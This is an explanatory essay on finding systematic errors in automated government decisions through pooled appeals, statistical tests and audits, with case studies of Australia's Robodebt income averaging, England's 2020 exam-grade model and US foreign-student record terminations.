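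Dai and colleagues knew in hindsight which side effect to look for, although doctors had published case studies about it by early 2021. The government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so the researchers estimated each group's size by multiplying the two rates. They also assumed that no group would file mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate. Manufacturers and health professionals must report certain events to VAERS, whereas appeals are voluntary.

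Outsiders who want to run such a test may also lack up-to-date records. The BMJ, a medical journal, found that the public version of VAERS contains only initial reports and that officials keep updates and corrections in a separate system. Officials said this protected patients' confidentiality. Published appeals data could have the same weakness, since a later stage of review often changes the result.

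The mortgage trial is closer to an automated decision system. US lenders must publish data on their mortgage decisions, and journalists at The Markup had found racial disparities in the 2019 data even among applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues studied the 183,000 applicants whom three of the largest lenders had refused. They counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant's debts were low relative to income, and monitored 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

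Nobody had reported these refusals, so the reports were simulated in three ways. In the first version, the applicants with the healthiest finances reported 90% of the time and those with the worst finances 10%. In the second, every refused applicant reported. In the third, the rates from the first version were swapped, so most reports were unfounded. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings for the betting-style test.

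| Who reports | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.2 | Flagged group's true relative risk | Reports before the first alarm, β = 1.8 | Flagged group's true relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In one of the 100 orderings behind the 16,425 figure, the test raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

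The test still detected the disparity when some reports were unfounded, and it raised the alarm sooner. The groups it flagged were harmed somewhat less than those flagged without unfounded reports, but their harm was still well above average. When mostly applicants with poor finances reported, the flagged groups had an average relative risk of 1.76. The formula guarantees only 0.67 in that case, because β was 1.8 and the group most ready to report was 2.7 times as ready as the average.

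A faster test, whose guarantee holds only approximately, was less reliable. In one setting it raised an alarm after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged were barely worse off than everyone else, with an average true relative risk of 1.05.

The simulations don't cover the case of the seasonal workers and their appeal tool. A simulated applicant's chance of reporting depended only on their finances, so two people with equal finances were equally likely to report, regardless of their group. The measure of harm is also rough, because a lender can have good reasons to refuse someone with low debts.

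### Errors that hit every group alike

Comparing groups of people cannot reveal a fault that affects everyone equally. Suppose a software update starts losing one in ten uploaded payslips, regardless of who sent them. The number of appeals might double, but seasonal workers would still file the same share of them, so the test would not detect the fault.

The analyst can often get around this by grouping decisions instead of people. Dai and colleagues point out that a group could be everyone who received a particular batch of a medicine, which would help find badly made batches. For an automated decision system, a group could be all the decisions made by one version of the software or under one rule. If version 7 makes 30% of the decisions but 60% of the appeals are against its decisions, its β is 2.

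Comparing versions also reduces the bias that arises because some people are more likely to appeal than others, since claimants do not know which version handled their case. But this works only while the versions run side by side on similar cases. If the agency moves everyone to version 7 on the first of March and a chatbot that helps people appeal becomes popular that month, the extra appeals will look like a fault in the software. An agency can avoid this by using the new version on a randomly chosen half of its cases for a month and comparing appeals between the two halves.

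The reversal rate is also informative if the agency breaks it down. In the table below, an agency's overall reversal rate barely changes while appeals double.

| Reason for the original refusal | Appeals last quarter | Share reversed | Appeals this quarter | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed deadline | 400 | 20% | 1,000 | 15% |
| Missing document | 400 | 50% | 700 | 40% |
| Earnings too high | 200 | 20% | 300 | 60% |
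| All | 1,000 | 32% | 2,000 | 30.5% |

The earnings row suggests that something changed in how the software calculates earnings. A manager who sees only the bottom row will miss this and conclude that more people are appealing and that the decisions are about as good as before. A flood of weak appeals would lower reversal rates, as in the other two rows, so chatbots are unlikely to explain a rise during such a flood. The rise might still have an innocent explanation, such as a new tool that helps people attach the right payslips or a decision by managers to stop defending small cases.

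Recording why reviewers reversed each decision helps separate these explanations. If most reversals followed a new document, the agency should look at how it asks for documents. Wrong data in the file suggest a fault in the database that supplied them, and a rule that the software applied wrongly suggests a fault in the code. If reviewers keep finding that the rule itself conflicts with the law, correcting the code will not help. Settled cases need their own category, or they will be counted as withdrawals, as they were at the Dutch Council of State.

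A reviewer can choose a reason from a list in a few seconds, but a busy reviewer may choose whichever comes first, so someone should reread a sample of the cases.

None of these comparisons can reveal a fault that has affected every decision since the system began, because there is no earlier version to compare with and no jump in the figures. Staff have come to regard the reversal rate as normal. To find such a fault, the agency needs a standard from outside the system, such as a fresh check of the decisions against the law.

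### Appeals from the same template

Dai and colleagues' test assumes that reports arrive independently, and AI-assisted appeals often do not. A video that shows fruit pickers how to appeal, with a link to a tool, might prompt 30 of them to appeal in an afternoon. Under the bets described above, 27 appeals in a row from seasonal workers turn $1 into more than $400, so the video would set off the alarm.

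They note that the test can work without this assumption, but the analyst would then need some idea of which appeals belong together. An agency could count all the appeals from one campaign as a single report, but that would be too strict if the same fault had cost each of the 30 fruit pickers money. It makes more sense to investigate the burst by having reviewers fully decide ten of the 30 appeals, chosen at random. If eight of the ten deserve to succeed, the video has probably drawn attention to a fault, whereas if only one does, most of the burst is due to the video itself.

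Chatbots can also produce clusters of mistaken arguments. A chatbot trained on accounts of the Michigan case might suggest to every claimant that the agency averaged their wages. An analyst who sorted appeals by argument would then find a cluster about averaging, even if the agency never averages wages. Sorting appeals by details in the agency's own records, such as the rule, the software version and the figures it used, is safer because a chatbot cannot change those.

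Templates have an advantage, however, because a tool can ask every user the same questions. Suppose Michigan's claimants had used a tool that asked for the weekly wages in the agency's notice and the wages on their payslips. After a few dozen appeals, an analyst could have noticed that the agency's weekly figure always equalled the quarter's total divided by 13. A high β for some group of claimants would not have revealed this faulty calculation.

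The company behind the tool might notice the pattern before the agency does, just as the Dutch lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed one among her clients. But the company sees only its own users. To calculate β, it would need to know how many people in each group were subject to the system, and usually only the agency can publish that.

Written comments can also reveal systematic errors. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues describe a hospital system that collected clinicians' comments on an AI tool that takes notes during appointments. Researchers sorted the comments into clusters, which revealed types of error that might affect patients' safety. Clustering lacks the statistical guarantee of a running test, but the analyst does not have to decide in advance which groups or faults to look for.

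### Checking decisions at random

An auditor who checks randomly chosen decisions does not have to worry about who appeals. The sample can be small if the error is common. If an error affects 5% of decisions, a randomly chosen decision has a 95% chance of being free of it, and the chance that 59 decisions are all free of it is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. A random sample of 59 therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision, whether the system has made 10,000 decisions or 10 million.

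This includes wrongful approvals, which appeals almost never reveal, as long as the auditor samples all decisions and not only refusals.

Detecting rarer errors requires much larger samples. The table assumes that a system makes a million decisions a year, that a fault in it causes wrongful denials, and that one in ten of the people affected files an appeal.

| Share of decisions affected | Decisions to check for a 95% chance of finding one | People affected in a year | Appeals about the fault in a year |
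|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 | 10 |

If a full check takes two hours, one person can check 59 decisions in about three weeks. Checking 29,956 would take more than 30 years. The ten people who appeal about the rarest fault have already flagged their own cases, but their appeals will be lost among thousands of others unless somebody groups them by rule or subject.

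An auditor who finds one wrong decision among 59 could easily mistake a systematic error for a clerk's slip. To have a 95% chance of finding at least three examples of an error that affects 5% of decisions, the auditor would have to check 124.

Appeals also add information that the files lack. An auditor who read HMRC's file on the Tesco worker would have found a departure from the UK and no return, just as the software did, and might have approved the decision. To avoid this, auditors must check outside sources, such as payroll records, or contact the people affected. Appeals also arrive every day, whereas an audit covers the week or month it sampled.

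Appeals and audits work best together, because a small audit can show whether a group's many appeals come from a faulty rule or from its use of an appeal tool. Suppose both agencies in the seasonal workers' example refuse one in ten claims from each group. At the agency with the faulty rule, 20% of the refusals of seasonal workers are wrong, compared with 9% of the refusals of other claimants. At the agency whose seasonal workers use the appeal tool, 10% of the refusals in each group are wrong. An auditor who checked 300 refusals from each group would expect to find about 60 errors for seasonal workers and 27 for the others at the first agency, and about 30 for each group at the second.

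That means reading 600 files. Without the appeals, the auditor would not know which group to look at and would have to read 6,000 files to check 300 refusals from each of 20 groups.

### How rarely anyone pools complaints

Organisations that already collect complaints seldom look for patterns in them. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting*, Dai and colleagues compare two American examples. The officials who run the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System watch for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have found several that doctors now recognise. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) instead leaves each complaint to the company concerned. As far as Dai and colleagues knew, the patterns in the CFPB's database had not led to any enforcement action or new law, although academics who analysed the complaints together had found troubling trends.

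Databases of AI incidents mostly collect news stories about many different AI systems, which makes it hard to see that one system keeps making the same mistake.

Two projects show what outsiders can achieve by pooling people's data. In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to install a browser extension and report YouTube videos they regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. FairFare, a tool that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, gave them figures they could use to organise and contributed to legislation. The organisers of both projects chose a narrow question in advance, which is easier than looking for faults nobody has thought of.

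The Dutch city that uses the Avola welfare software has most of the parts of a pooling scheme, but nobody seems to have connected them. It publishes a register that lists 18 algorithms in use, and the entry for Avola describes the data, the caseworker's role and the complaints procedure. The city also shares incident reports with the software's developer. When de Troya and colleagues asked campaigners and staff from the municipal ombudsman to map the system, one campaigner could not tell whether these reports concerned individual cases or were only technical logs.

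The campaigners also listed other places where people could complain, including the Dutch data protection authority, the civil courts and the ombudsman. If ten people affected by the same fault complain to four different bodies, none may receive enough complaints to notice it. The register would be an obvious place to combine these numbers. For each algorithm, it could show how many people had contested its decisions, under which rule and software version, and how many had won. It now shows no error rates, and for the assessment of the tool's effect on fundamental rights it gives only the word "yes".

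Someone would also have to run the scheme. The agency or company that operates the system has the best information, including the dates of every update, and can correct a fault itself, but it can also ignore or bury what it finds. An outside body can bring public pressure or a lawsuit, but it needs the operator to provide a breakdown of everyone subject to the system. Outside projects often run out of money. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked drivers' pay, no longer exists.

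Whoever runs the scheme should also publish in advance what will trigger an investigation. Otherwise an agency can find a reason to dismiss each alarm. Even a published finding may not produce a visible correction. YouTube responded publicly to Mozilla's study but never revealed whether it had changed its recommendations as a result.

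## Why won appeals can leave a system unchanged: Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used software to find and recover welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2020. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals began to reject the software's method in 2016, and in March 2017 one of them explained why it was unlawful. The government kept using the method to send demands to other people until November 2019. The Australian reviewers mostly rejected the method, whereas reviewers in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal upheld a faulty rule for years.

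### How averaging created debts

In Australia, people who work while on a benefit report their earnings each fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight falls as those earnings rise. The tax office held only the total that employers had reported for a longer period, often a whole year. To compare the two, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits as Centrelink, divided the year's pay by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, sets out these steps.

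Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, or $13,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims a benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. The software divides $13,000 by 26 and treats her as earning $500 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she appears to have been overpaid $200 each fortnight, or $2,600 in all. The department also assumed that the recipient was at fault and added a 10% "recovery fee", so it would demand $2,860.

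Other people with the same annual pay could have very different histories. Everyone in this table earned $13,000 in the year and claimed a benefit from January to June.

| When the person worked | Earnings reported while on benefit | True overpayment | Overpayment the software finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December, $1,000 a fortnight | None | $0 | $2,600 |
| All year, $500 a fortnight | $500 a fortnight | $0 | $0 |
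| All year, $500 a fortnight | None | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| January to June, $1,000 a fortnight | None | $5,850 | $2,600 |

The first person is honest and the third is not, but their tax records and their reports to Centrelink are identical, so no calculation from those records alone can tell them apart. Averaging is accurate for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits do casual or part-time work. Averaging also misses more than half of the fourth person's real debt, and that person has no reason to appeal.

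Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake when it spread a quarter's wages over 13 weeks. Australia averaged income over a year, which made errors more likely because more people change jobs or hours within a year than within three months.

### Who had to prove what

Human Services had compared tax and benefit records long before Robodebt. Justice Emilios Kyrou, then president of the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals, explained in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024) that a compliance officer used to take the files most likely to contain an overpayment and often asked the recipient and the employer for details. Under Robodebt, officers no longer asked employers. The department gave recipients an income figure and left them to show it was wrong. If they did not reply, or the department found their explanation unsatisfactory, it raised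 a debt based on their averaged income.

The reviews went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so replying could require finding payslips from a job that had ended years earlier. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people the department tried to contact did not respond, far more than it had assumed when it planned the scheme. With that many people not responding, averaging would decide most cases, although officials described it as a last resort.

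Treating silence as proof of a debt also distorted the department's main evidence that the scheme worked. About 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 ended in a debt. Critics called the other 20% the error rate, and the department denied that these letters were errors. Neither view gives the true error rate, because the 80% included people who had not replied and might not have owed the money.

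The department could recover a debt from a person's benefit or tax refund, or pass it to collectors who earned a commission. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that in 2017 Centrelink took $11,500 from the bank account of Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse in Melbourne, after she had agreed to a payment plan. Rhys Cauzzo died by suicide while facing a debt that he did not owe and did not know how to disprove, according to journalist Rick Morton in Crikey's *Cut Through podcast transcript* (2026). The public inquiry into the scheme found that deaths like his may have led to reviews of individual cases, but never to a review of how the department raised debts.

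### What the tribunal decided

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which had two tiers for these cases. At the first tier, a member heard the person in private, without the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision. At the second tier, both sides had to take part, and the tribunal usually published the decision.

That public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), counted the first-tier rulings on averaging from 2016 to 2022. In 431 of them, members were not satisfied that the debt was accurate because the department had used averaging for all or part of it. In about 114 others, members accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Kyrou cites these figures from the inquiry's report. Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, told parliament the first number was 424, according to the Department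 of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

Tribunal members found the scheme unlawful in only some of the 431 rulings. The count also covers more than two years after the government stopped averaging, so some rulings came too late to serve as a warning.

The clearest warning came on 8 March 2017 from Terry Carney, a law professor with almost 40 years' service on the tribunal. Carney had asked Human Services to answer several questions of law in writing and invited it to the hearing. The department's submission left two questions unanswered and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful, and nobody from the department attended. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from the person's actual fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain from employers.

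Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. In September he learned by email that his appointment would not continue. The Canberra Times reported that the Royal Commission found too little evidence to conclude that the government had removed anyone to prevent scrutiny. The newspaper also noted that the rulings for and against averaging differed in quality. According to the Commission, the members who accepted averaging had not considered the legal provisions that might make it unlawful.

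### Why the department left the rulings alone

When Human Services lost at the first tier, its lawyers considered whether to appeal, but they found no legal error in Carney's first ruling and no grounds to challenge it, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. His reasoning applied to other averaged debts too, but Human Services treated the ruling as a decision about one person. It did not mention the ruling to tribunal members in later cases, and it felt free to keep averaging because some members still accepted the method.

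People who won had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take their cases to the tier where the result would become public. In May 2018 one of its lawyers advised it not to challenge another unfavourable ruling because an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole scheme. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, then dropped an appeal in that case. The 114 or so people who lost could have appealed, but they had no way to find out that others had won on the same point.

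The department also had little to lose financially by accepting defeats in private. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each. If the 431 successful appeals involved the same average sum, losing them all cost about $850,000, roughly 0.1% of the total. A public defeat put the whole $750 million at risk. Even if the department had been 99% sure of winning at the second tier, appealing a single case would have risked an expected loss of $7.5 million to save about $2,000. No document shows that anyone did this calculation, but the lawyer's advice in May 2018 rests on the same reasoning.

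More appeals would have made little financial difference to the department. Ten times as many defeats would have cost it about $8.5 million, just over 1% of the money recovered. Enough appeals to hurt the department financially would have overwhelmed the tribunal first. At its rate of 13,000 decisions a year, the tribunal would have needed nearly eight years to decide 100,000 appeals.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose job includes finding systemic faults that individual appeals miss, investigated the scheme in early 2017. Social Services had held a legal opinion since December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with benefits law. The department first withheld the opinion from the Ombudsman, then handed it over with a false explanation. The Ombudsman's report, published in April 2017, a month after Carney's ruling, included an assurance from the head of Social Services that the scheme complied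 with the law. Both departments later cited the report to defend the scheme. The Ombudsman's office seems not to have known about the tribunal rulings, which it could not look up.

Public complaints had more effect than appeals for a while. After an outcry over the summer of 2016–17, the minister brought back a manual step before averaging. From February to August 2017, the department suspended averaging for people who had not finished their reviews, then resumed it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) reports about 220,000 reviews in the online scheme's first phase and about 929,000 in the two later ones. About four in five of these reviews were therefore in phases that began around the time of Carney's first ruling or later.

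### How two court cases ended averaging

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton went to the Federal Court to challenge a decision to recover a debt from her. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, ran her case. Five days after she filed, the department recalculated her debt. The Royal Commission concluded that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on averaging. The challenge continued because a second Victoria Legal Aid client, Deanna Amato, filed a similar case in June.

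The cases forced the government to ask its own lawyers whether it could win. In March the government solicitor's office advised in draft that Masterton had good prospects and suggested getting an opinion from a senior barrister, possibly the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser in court. Officials took five months to request the opinion. On 24 September the Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with the law. In October another barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim.

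On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts solely from averages. Lawyers filed a class action the same day, and later that month the Federal Court declared Amato's debt invalid in orders the government had agreed to. The scheme closed on 30 June 2020.

Two lawsuits took less than ten months to stop a practice that had continued for two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling. Their legal argument was much the same as his, but a court judgment would be public, and the department could not decline to take part or treat the judgment as applying to only one person. Legal Aid could also bring a new case when the department conceded the old one, which an individual appellant could not do.

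Carney's experience also suggests how much publicity mattered. In April 2018, after leaving the tribunal, he published a journal article arguing that averaging had no legal basis. The article and another tribunal ruling led Social Services to commission advice from the law firm Clayton Utz in July. His five unpublished rulings had prompted no outside advice in the year before.

### Counting the people and the money

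The published totals differ because they count different things. The 381,000 people had paid money they did not owe. Shorten's figure of 433,000 victims (The New Daily, 2023) probably includes people who had received a demand but paid nothing. His figure is close to the roughly 430,000 debts in the 2020 class action settlement.

The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the broadest figure, "more than 500,000 victims", without defining it. The figure may include people under review who never received a demand. In October 2022 the government closed almost 200,000 unfinished reviews, and it had told about 124,000 of the people under review that it was investigating them, according to The New Daily (2023). Those 124,000 people and Shorten's 433,000 would total 557,000 if nobody belonged to both groups.

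The 2020 settlement had a headline value of $1.2 billion, which included more than $720 million in refunds and almost $112 million in compensation, according to the legal magazine LSJ. Most of the rest was debts that the government had stopped trying to collect. The compensation averaged about $260 for each of the 430,000 debts. Evidence at the Royal Commission later showed how soon officials had begun to doubt that the scheme was legal. Lawyers then reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

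The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, but the Royal Commission estimated that the scheme saved about $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind back, a net loss of about $565 million. Accepting each defeat in private cost the department little, but the delay in ending the scheme made the eventual bill much larger.

### Reading every ruling

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Human Services branch responsible for appeals, told the Royal Commission she had never read Carney's ruling. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is an average of fewer than three per person each month, though the staff had other work, including the department's internal reviews. But the department's lawyers already had to consider whether to appeal against rulings it had lost, so someone was reading many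 of those rulings individually.

The Royal Commission found that neither department had a system for reviewing tribunal decisions together, following the legal principles in them or bringing important ones to senior officials. Language models could now do much of this. A model could read each ruling on the day it arrived and record the outcome, the rule in dispute and the member's reason for rejecting the department's decision. At five cents a ruling, processing a year's decisions would cost $650. About 78 rulings a year, or one in 170, concerned averaging, so a lawyer could check every one the model flagged by reading one or two a week.

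Finding a fault by reading rulings is much easier than inferring it from the number of appeals each group files. The analyst does not need to estimate who is more likely to appeal, because the tribunal member has already investigated the case and written down the cause. A single well-reasoned ruling can be enough to identify the fault. Software that reads rulings therefore also works better when there are many AI-written appeals, as long as reviewers still have time to give proper reasons.

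Comparing the tribunal's rulings would have been most useful to the department, which received all of them. An AI service that helped people appeal could have done some of this from outside by asking users to send in their decisions. The tribunal published none of these, but each recipient was entitled to their own. After a few dozen uploads, the service could have told new users which argument was winning, and told journalists or Legal Aid that the same method lay behind the cases. But users would have had to come back after they won, when they had little reason to.

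### What officials already knew

The main objection to this idea is that officials already had the information. In April 2017, Bundy's branch sent the department's chief counsel summaries of tribunal cases about the scheme. An updated version in May included Carney's ruling and a note that there were no grounds for appeal. So somebody had pooled the cases by hand within about ten weeks of the ruling.

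The departments had other warnings besides the rulings. Social Services had its own legal opinion from 2014. In January 2017 lawyers at Human Services could find only weak arguments for averaging. That July a senior barrister, Peter Hanks, criticised the scheme's legal basis at a conference, and the chief counsel sent a summary of the talk to the head of the department the same evening. Clayton Utz advised in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. Social Services paid the firm's invoice but left the advice in draft for more than a year. Many of these people would have learned nothing new from a better way of detecting the fault.

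Some officials had a motive to ignore the won appeals. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission did not refer either for prosecution because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people it investigated, including the chief counsel and Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister.

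But the objection depends on everyone having known what only some people knew. The anti-corruption commission accepted that two officials who helped to develop the scheme honestly believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle from the earlier use of averaging as a last resort. Bundy said she had not read the 2014 opinion and had assumed that others had settled the matter. Renée Leon, who became head of Human Services in September 2017, heard about one of Carney's rulings from the chief counsel the next year. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" and was told no. A list of every tribunal ruling against averaging would have given her a reason to doubt that answer.

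Better detection would therefore have helped only if the results had reached people other than the officials who had designed and defended the scheme. A software report sent to the chief counsel would probably have been filed with the case summaries she already had. Sending it to Leon, the Ombudsman and the tribunal's members would have informed people who lacked the information and could act on it. Publishing it would have informed Legal Aid, which could go to court without the department's cooperation.

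### A duty to respond

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the benefits agency, now called Services Australia, identify first-tier rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials. It also recommended that Social Services make sure its head sees these rulings, and that the tribunal's successor publish them. It called for reviving the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body on government decision-making that lost its funding in 2015, the year Robodebt began.

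The government accepted all 56 recommendations in November 2023, some only in principle. Parliament replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in 2024. Kyrou described five changes in the bill, several of them direct responses to Robodebt:

- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that emerge from its cases, and report each year on what the tribunal has done about them.
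- A panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy, can decide cases of wider importance. Other members must normally consider its decisions in similar cases.
- The revived Council can inquire into systemic problems, and its reports go to parliament.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to take part in a hearing.
- The tribunal must publish a decision if the president considers that it involves a significant legal conclusion or has significant implications for policy.

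Kyrou thought that under these rules the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That seems plausible for a ruling as explicit as Carney's, but rulings that merely found a debt unproven, as many of the 431 did, might not have caught the president's attention. Kyrou acknowledged that an agency could still avoid a panel decision by settling the case, although the president could then alert ministers and the Council.

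The Commission's proposals on automation have moved more slowly. It wanted one legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and with rules and algorithms open to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body to audit such systems. The government promised to develop the framework, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for it in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*.

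None of the five changes makes an agency explain in public why it still uses a method that reviewers keep rejecting. The old law already required the head of the department to have regard to tribunal decisions, but that duty had no effect because nobody brought the rulings to the head's attention. A stronger duty would take effect automatically. For example, an agency that lost five rulings in a year for the same reason could be required, within 60 days, to appeal against one, change its method or publish its legal case for keeping it.

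Carney's five rulings alone would have triggered such a rule by early 2018. Human Services would then have had to publish the arguments its own lawyers had found weak, take a case to the second tier, or stop averaging. If it had stopped, it would have done so before the last phase of the scheme, which began in October 2018 and included about 247,000 reviews.

A fixed number of defeats is too strict a trigger for a large system, because reviewers sometimes reject a sound rule by mistake. If they did so in 2% of cases, a rule with 78 rulings a year would reach five defeats by chance in about one year in 50, but a rule with 1,000 rulings would do so every year. The trigger should therefore also require a minimum share of defeats, such as a fifth of the rulings that decide whether the method itself is sound. For averaging, the share was 79%. The calculation should exclude rulings on other questions,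 or many weak appeals could push the share below the minimum and release the agency from its duty. Settlements should count as defeats, since otherwise an agency could avoid the trigger by paying off the fifth appellant. The tribunal should also record the reason for each reversal, because an agency that wanted to keep its method could otherwise attribute identical defeats to different causes.

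## Cases in which many challenges did stop a system

The Australian government kept averaging incomes for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member explained why that was unlawful. Other governments have backed down much faster. In August 2020, England dropped its calculated exam grades four days after A-level students received them. In April 2025, US officials restored thousands of foreign students' records within weeks of ending them. In October 2025, HMRC stopped opening new Child Benefit enquiries about three months after it began rolling them out.

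### England's exam grades

The British government cancelled England's summer exams on 18 March 2020 because of Covid-19. These included GCSEs, which most students take at 16, and A-levels, which decide university places at 18. Students were to get the grade they would most likely have achieved, according to *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, the interim report by Ofqual, England's exams regulator.

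Teachers estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. All four UK nations planned to combine these estimates and rankings with earlier results, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*. In England, a school's past results largely determined how many of each grade a class could have, and the teachers' ranking determined which students got which grades.

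Suppose a school enters 20 students for chemistry, and about 10% of its recent chemistry students got an A. The teachers think five of this year's students deserve one. If this year's class did about as well in earlier exams as previous classes did, the model gives two A grades. The top two students in the ranking keep theirs, and the other three drop to a B, however good they are. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades because their schools had too little past data, which helped private schools, where such classes are more common.

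Results came out on 13 August. The model had lowered 39% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted, according to Tes, an education news site. Not all of these changes were mistakes, since teachers tend to be optimistic about their own students. But the model's predictive accuracy was only 60%, so it would often have given students the wrong grade.

Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had promised that students could use mock exam results as evidence in appeals. Ofqual published guidance on which mocks would count, then took it down after Williamson intervened, according to the BBC's *Ofqual warned grades system would not win public support*. The rules for appeals were therefore still unsettled when students began protesting in the streets. On 17 August, four days after results day, the government announced that it was abandoning the model, according to UK Parliament's *Ofqual questioned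 on summer exam results* (2020). Students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

Ofqual learned little new about its model from the protests. An internal paper of 1 May had warned of widespread dissatisfaction. The Independent's *Ofqual ‘chose to carry on’ despite concerns over exam results algorithm* reports that Robert Halfon, who chaired the House of Commons education committee, concluded that Ofqual had "serious doubts" and carried on. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs that with hindsight the policy was unlikely ever to have worked. Similar models had failed in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland had withdrawn its model two days before England's results came out.

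The reversal corrected grades that were too low but left those that were too high unchanged. Taylor warned that the 2020 results would affect the next year's students, who would compete for the same opportunities. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *OSR publish review of the approach to developing statistical models* reported a worry that public bodies had become less willing to use statistical models for fear of a backlash.

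### Student records in the United States

The US government keeps a record of every foreign student in a database called SEVIS (Student and Exchange Visitor Information System). On its website, the government advises students to apply for reinstatement or leave the country at once if it ends their records because they broke their visa conditions.

In March 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began running students' names through the National Crime Information Center, a police database. Andre Watson, a senior official, described the process at a hearing in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). His staff of 10 to 20 people, with contractors, ran just under 1.3 million names in batches over two to three weeks. They got more than 16,000 hits, checked whether the student and the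 person in the database were the same, and sent about 6,400 names to the State Department.

The database includes missing persons and people who were arrested but never convicted. Watson testified that his staff had reviewed the hits case by case and sorted them by charge and outcome. The emails suggest that this review did not protect many people. On the afternoon of 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a spreadsheet listing 735 students. The department replied in less than 24 hours, and 15 minutes later an ICE division chief ordered staff to terminate all the students' records.

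One of the 735 was Akshar Patel, who was about to graduate in information systems. Police had once cited him for reckless driving, and the spreadsheet listed the case as dismissed. Patel had already disclosed the case to the government at least twice. His lawyer, Brad Banias, represented about 125 students and told the court that none of them had received advance notice.

By late April, the students had filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in more than 50 cases across at least 23 states had ordered the government to temporarily undo the terminations, according to Politico, as quoted by Common Dreams. Banias put the number of suits at about 60. A single order in Atlanta covered 133 students, according to CBS News' *Trump administration backs down on terminating thousands of student visa records*.

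On 25 April a government lawyer announced that ICE would restore more than 4,700 records, including those of students who had not sued, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA, a Texas television station. Charles Kuck, an immigration lawyer, explained the reversal by saying "They got tired of losing," according to Michigan Public's *Minor infractions lead to big problems for international students* (2025).

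Watson gave his detailed account on 29 April, four days after the reversal. The lawyers had already guessed from their clients' histories that ICE was matching names, and the judges had not needed the details to act, as Mansi Reddy Bushireddy's case shows. Police in Texas arrested her for shoplifting in 2023, and prosecutors dropped the charge after she completed a course and community service. The government's own spreadsheet had "DISMISSED" next to her name, and the regulations on criminal activity require a conviction for a violent crime that carries more than a year in prison. ICE ended her record on 4 April 2025, she sued on 11 April, and a judge ordered ICE to restore the record on 21 April.

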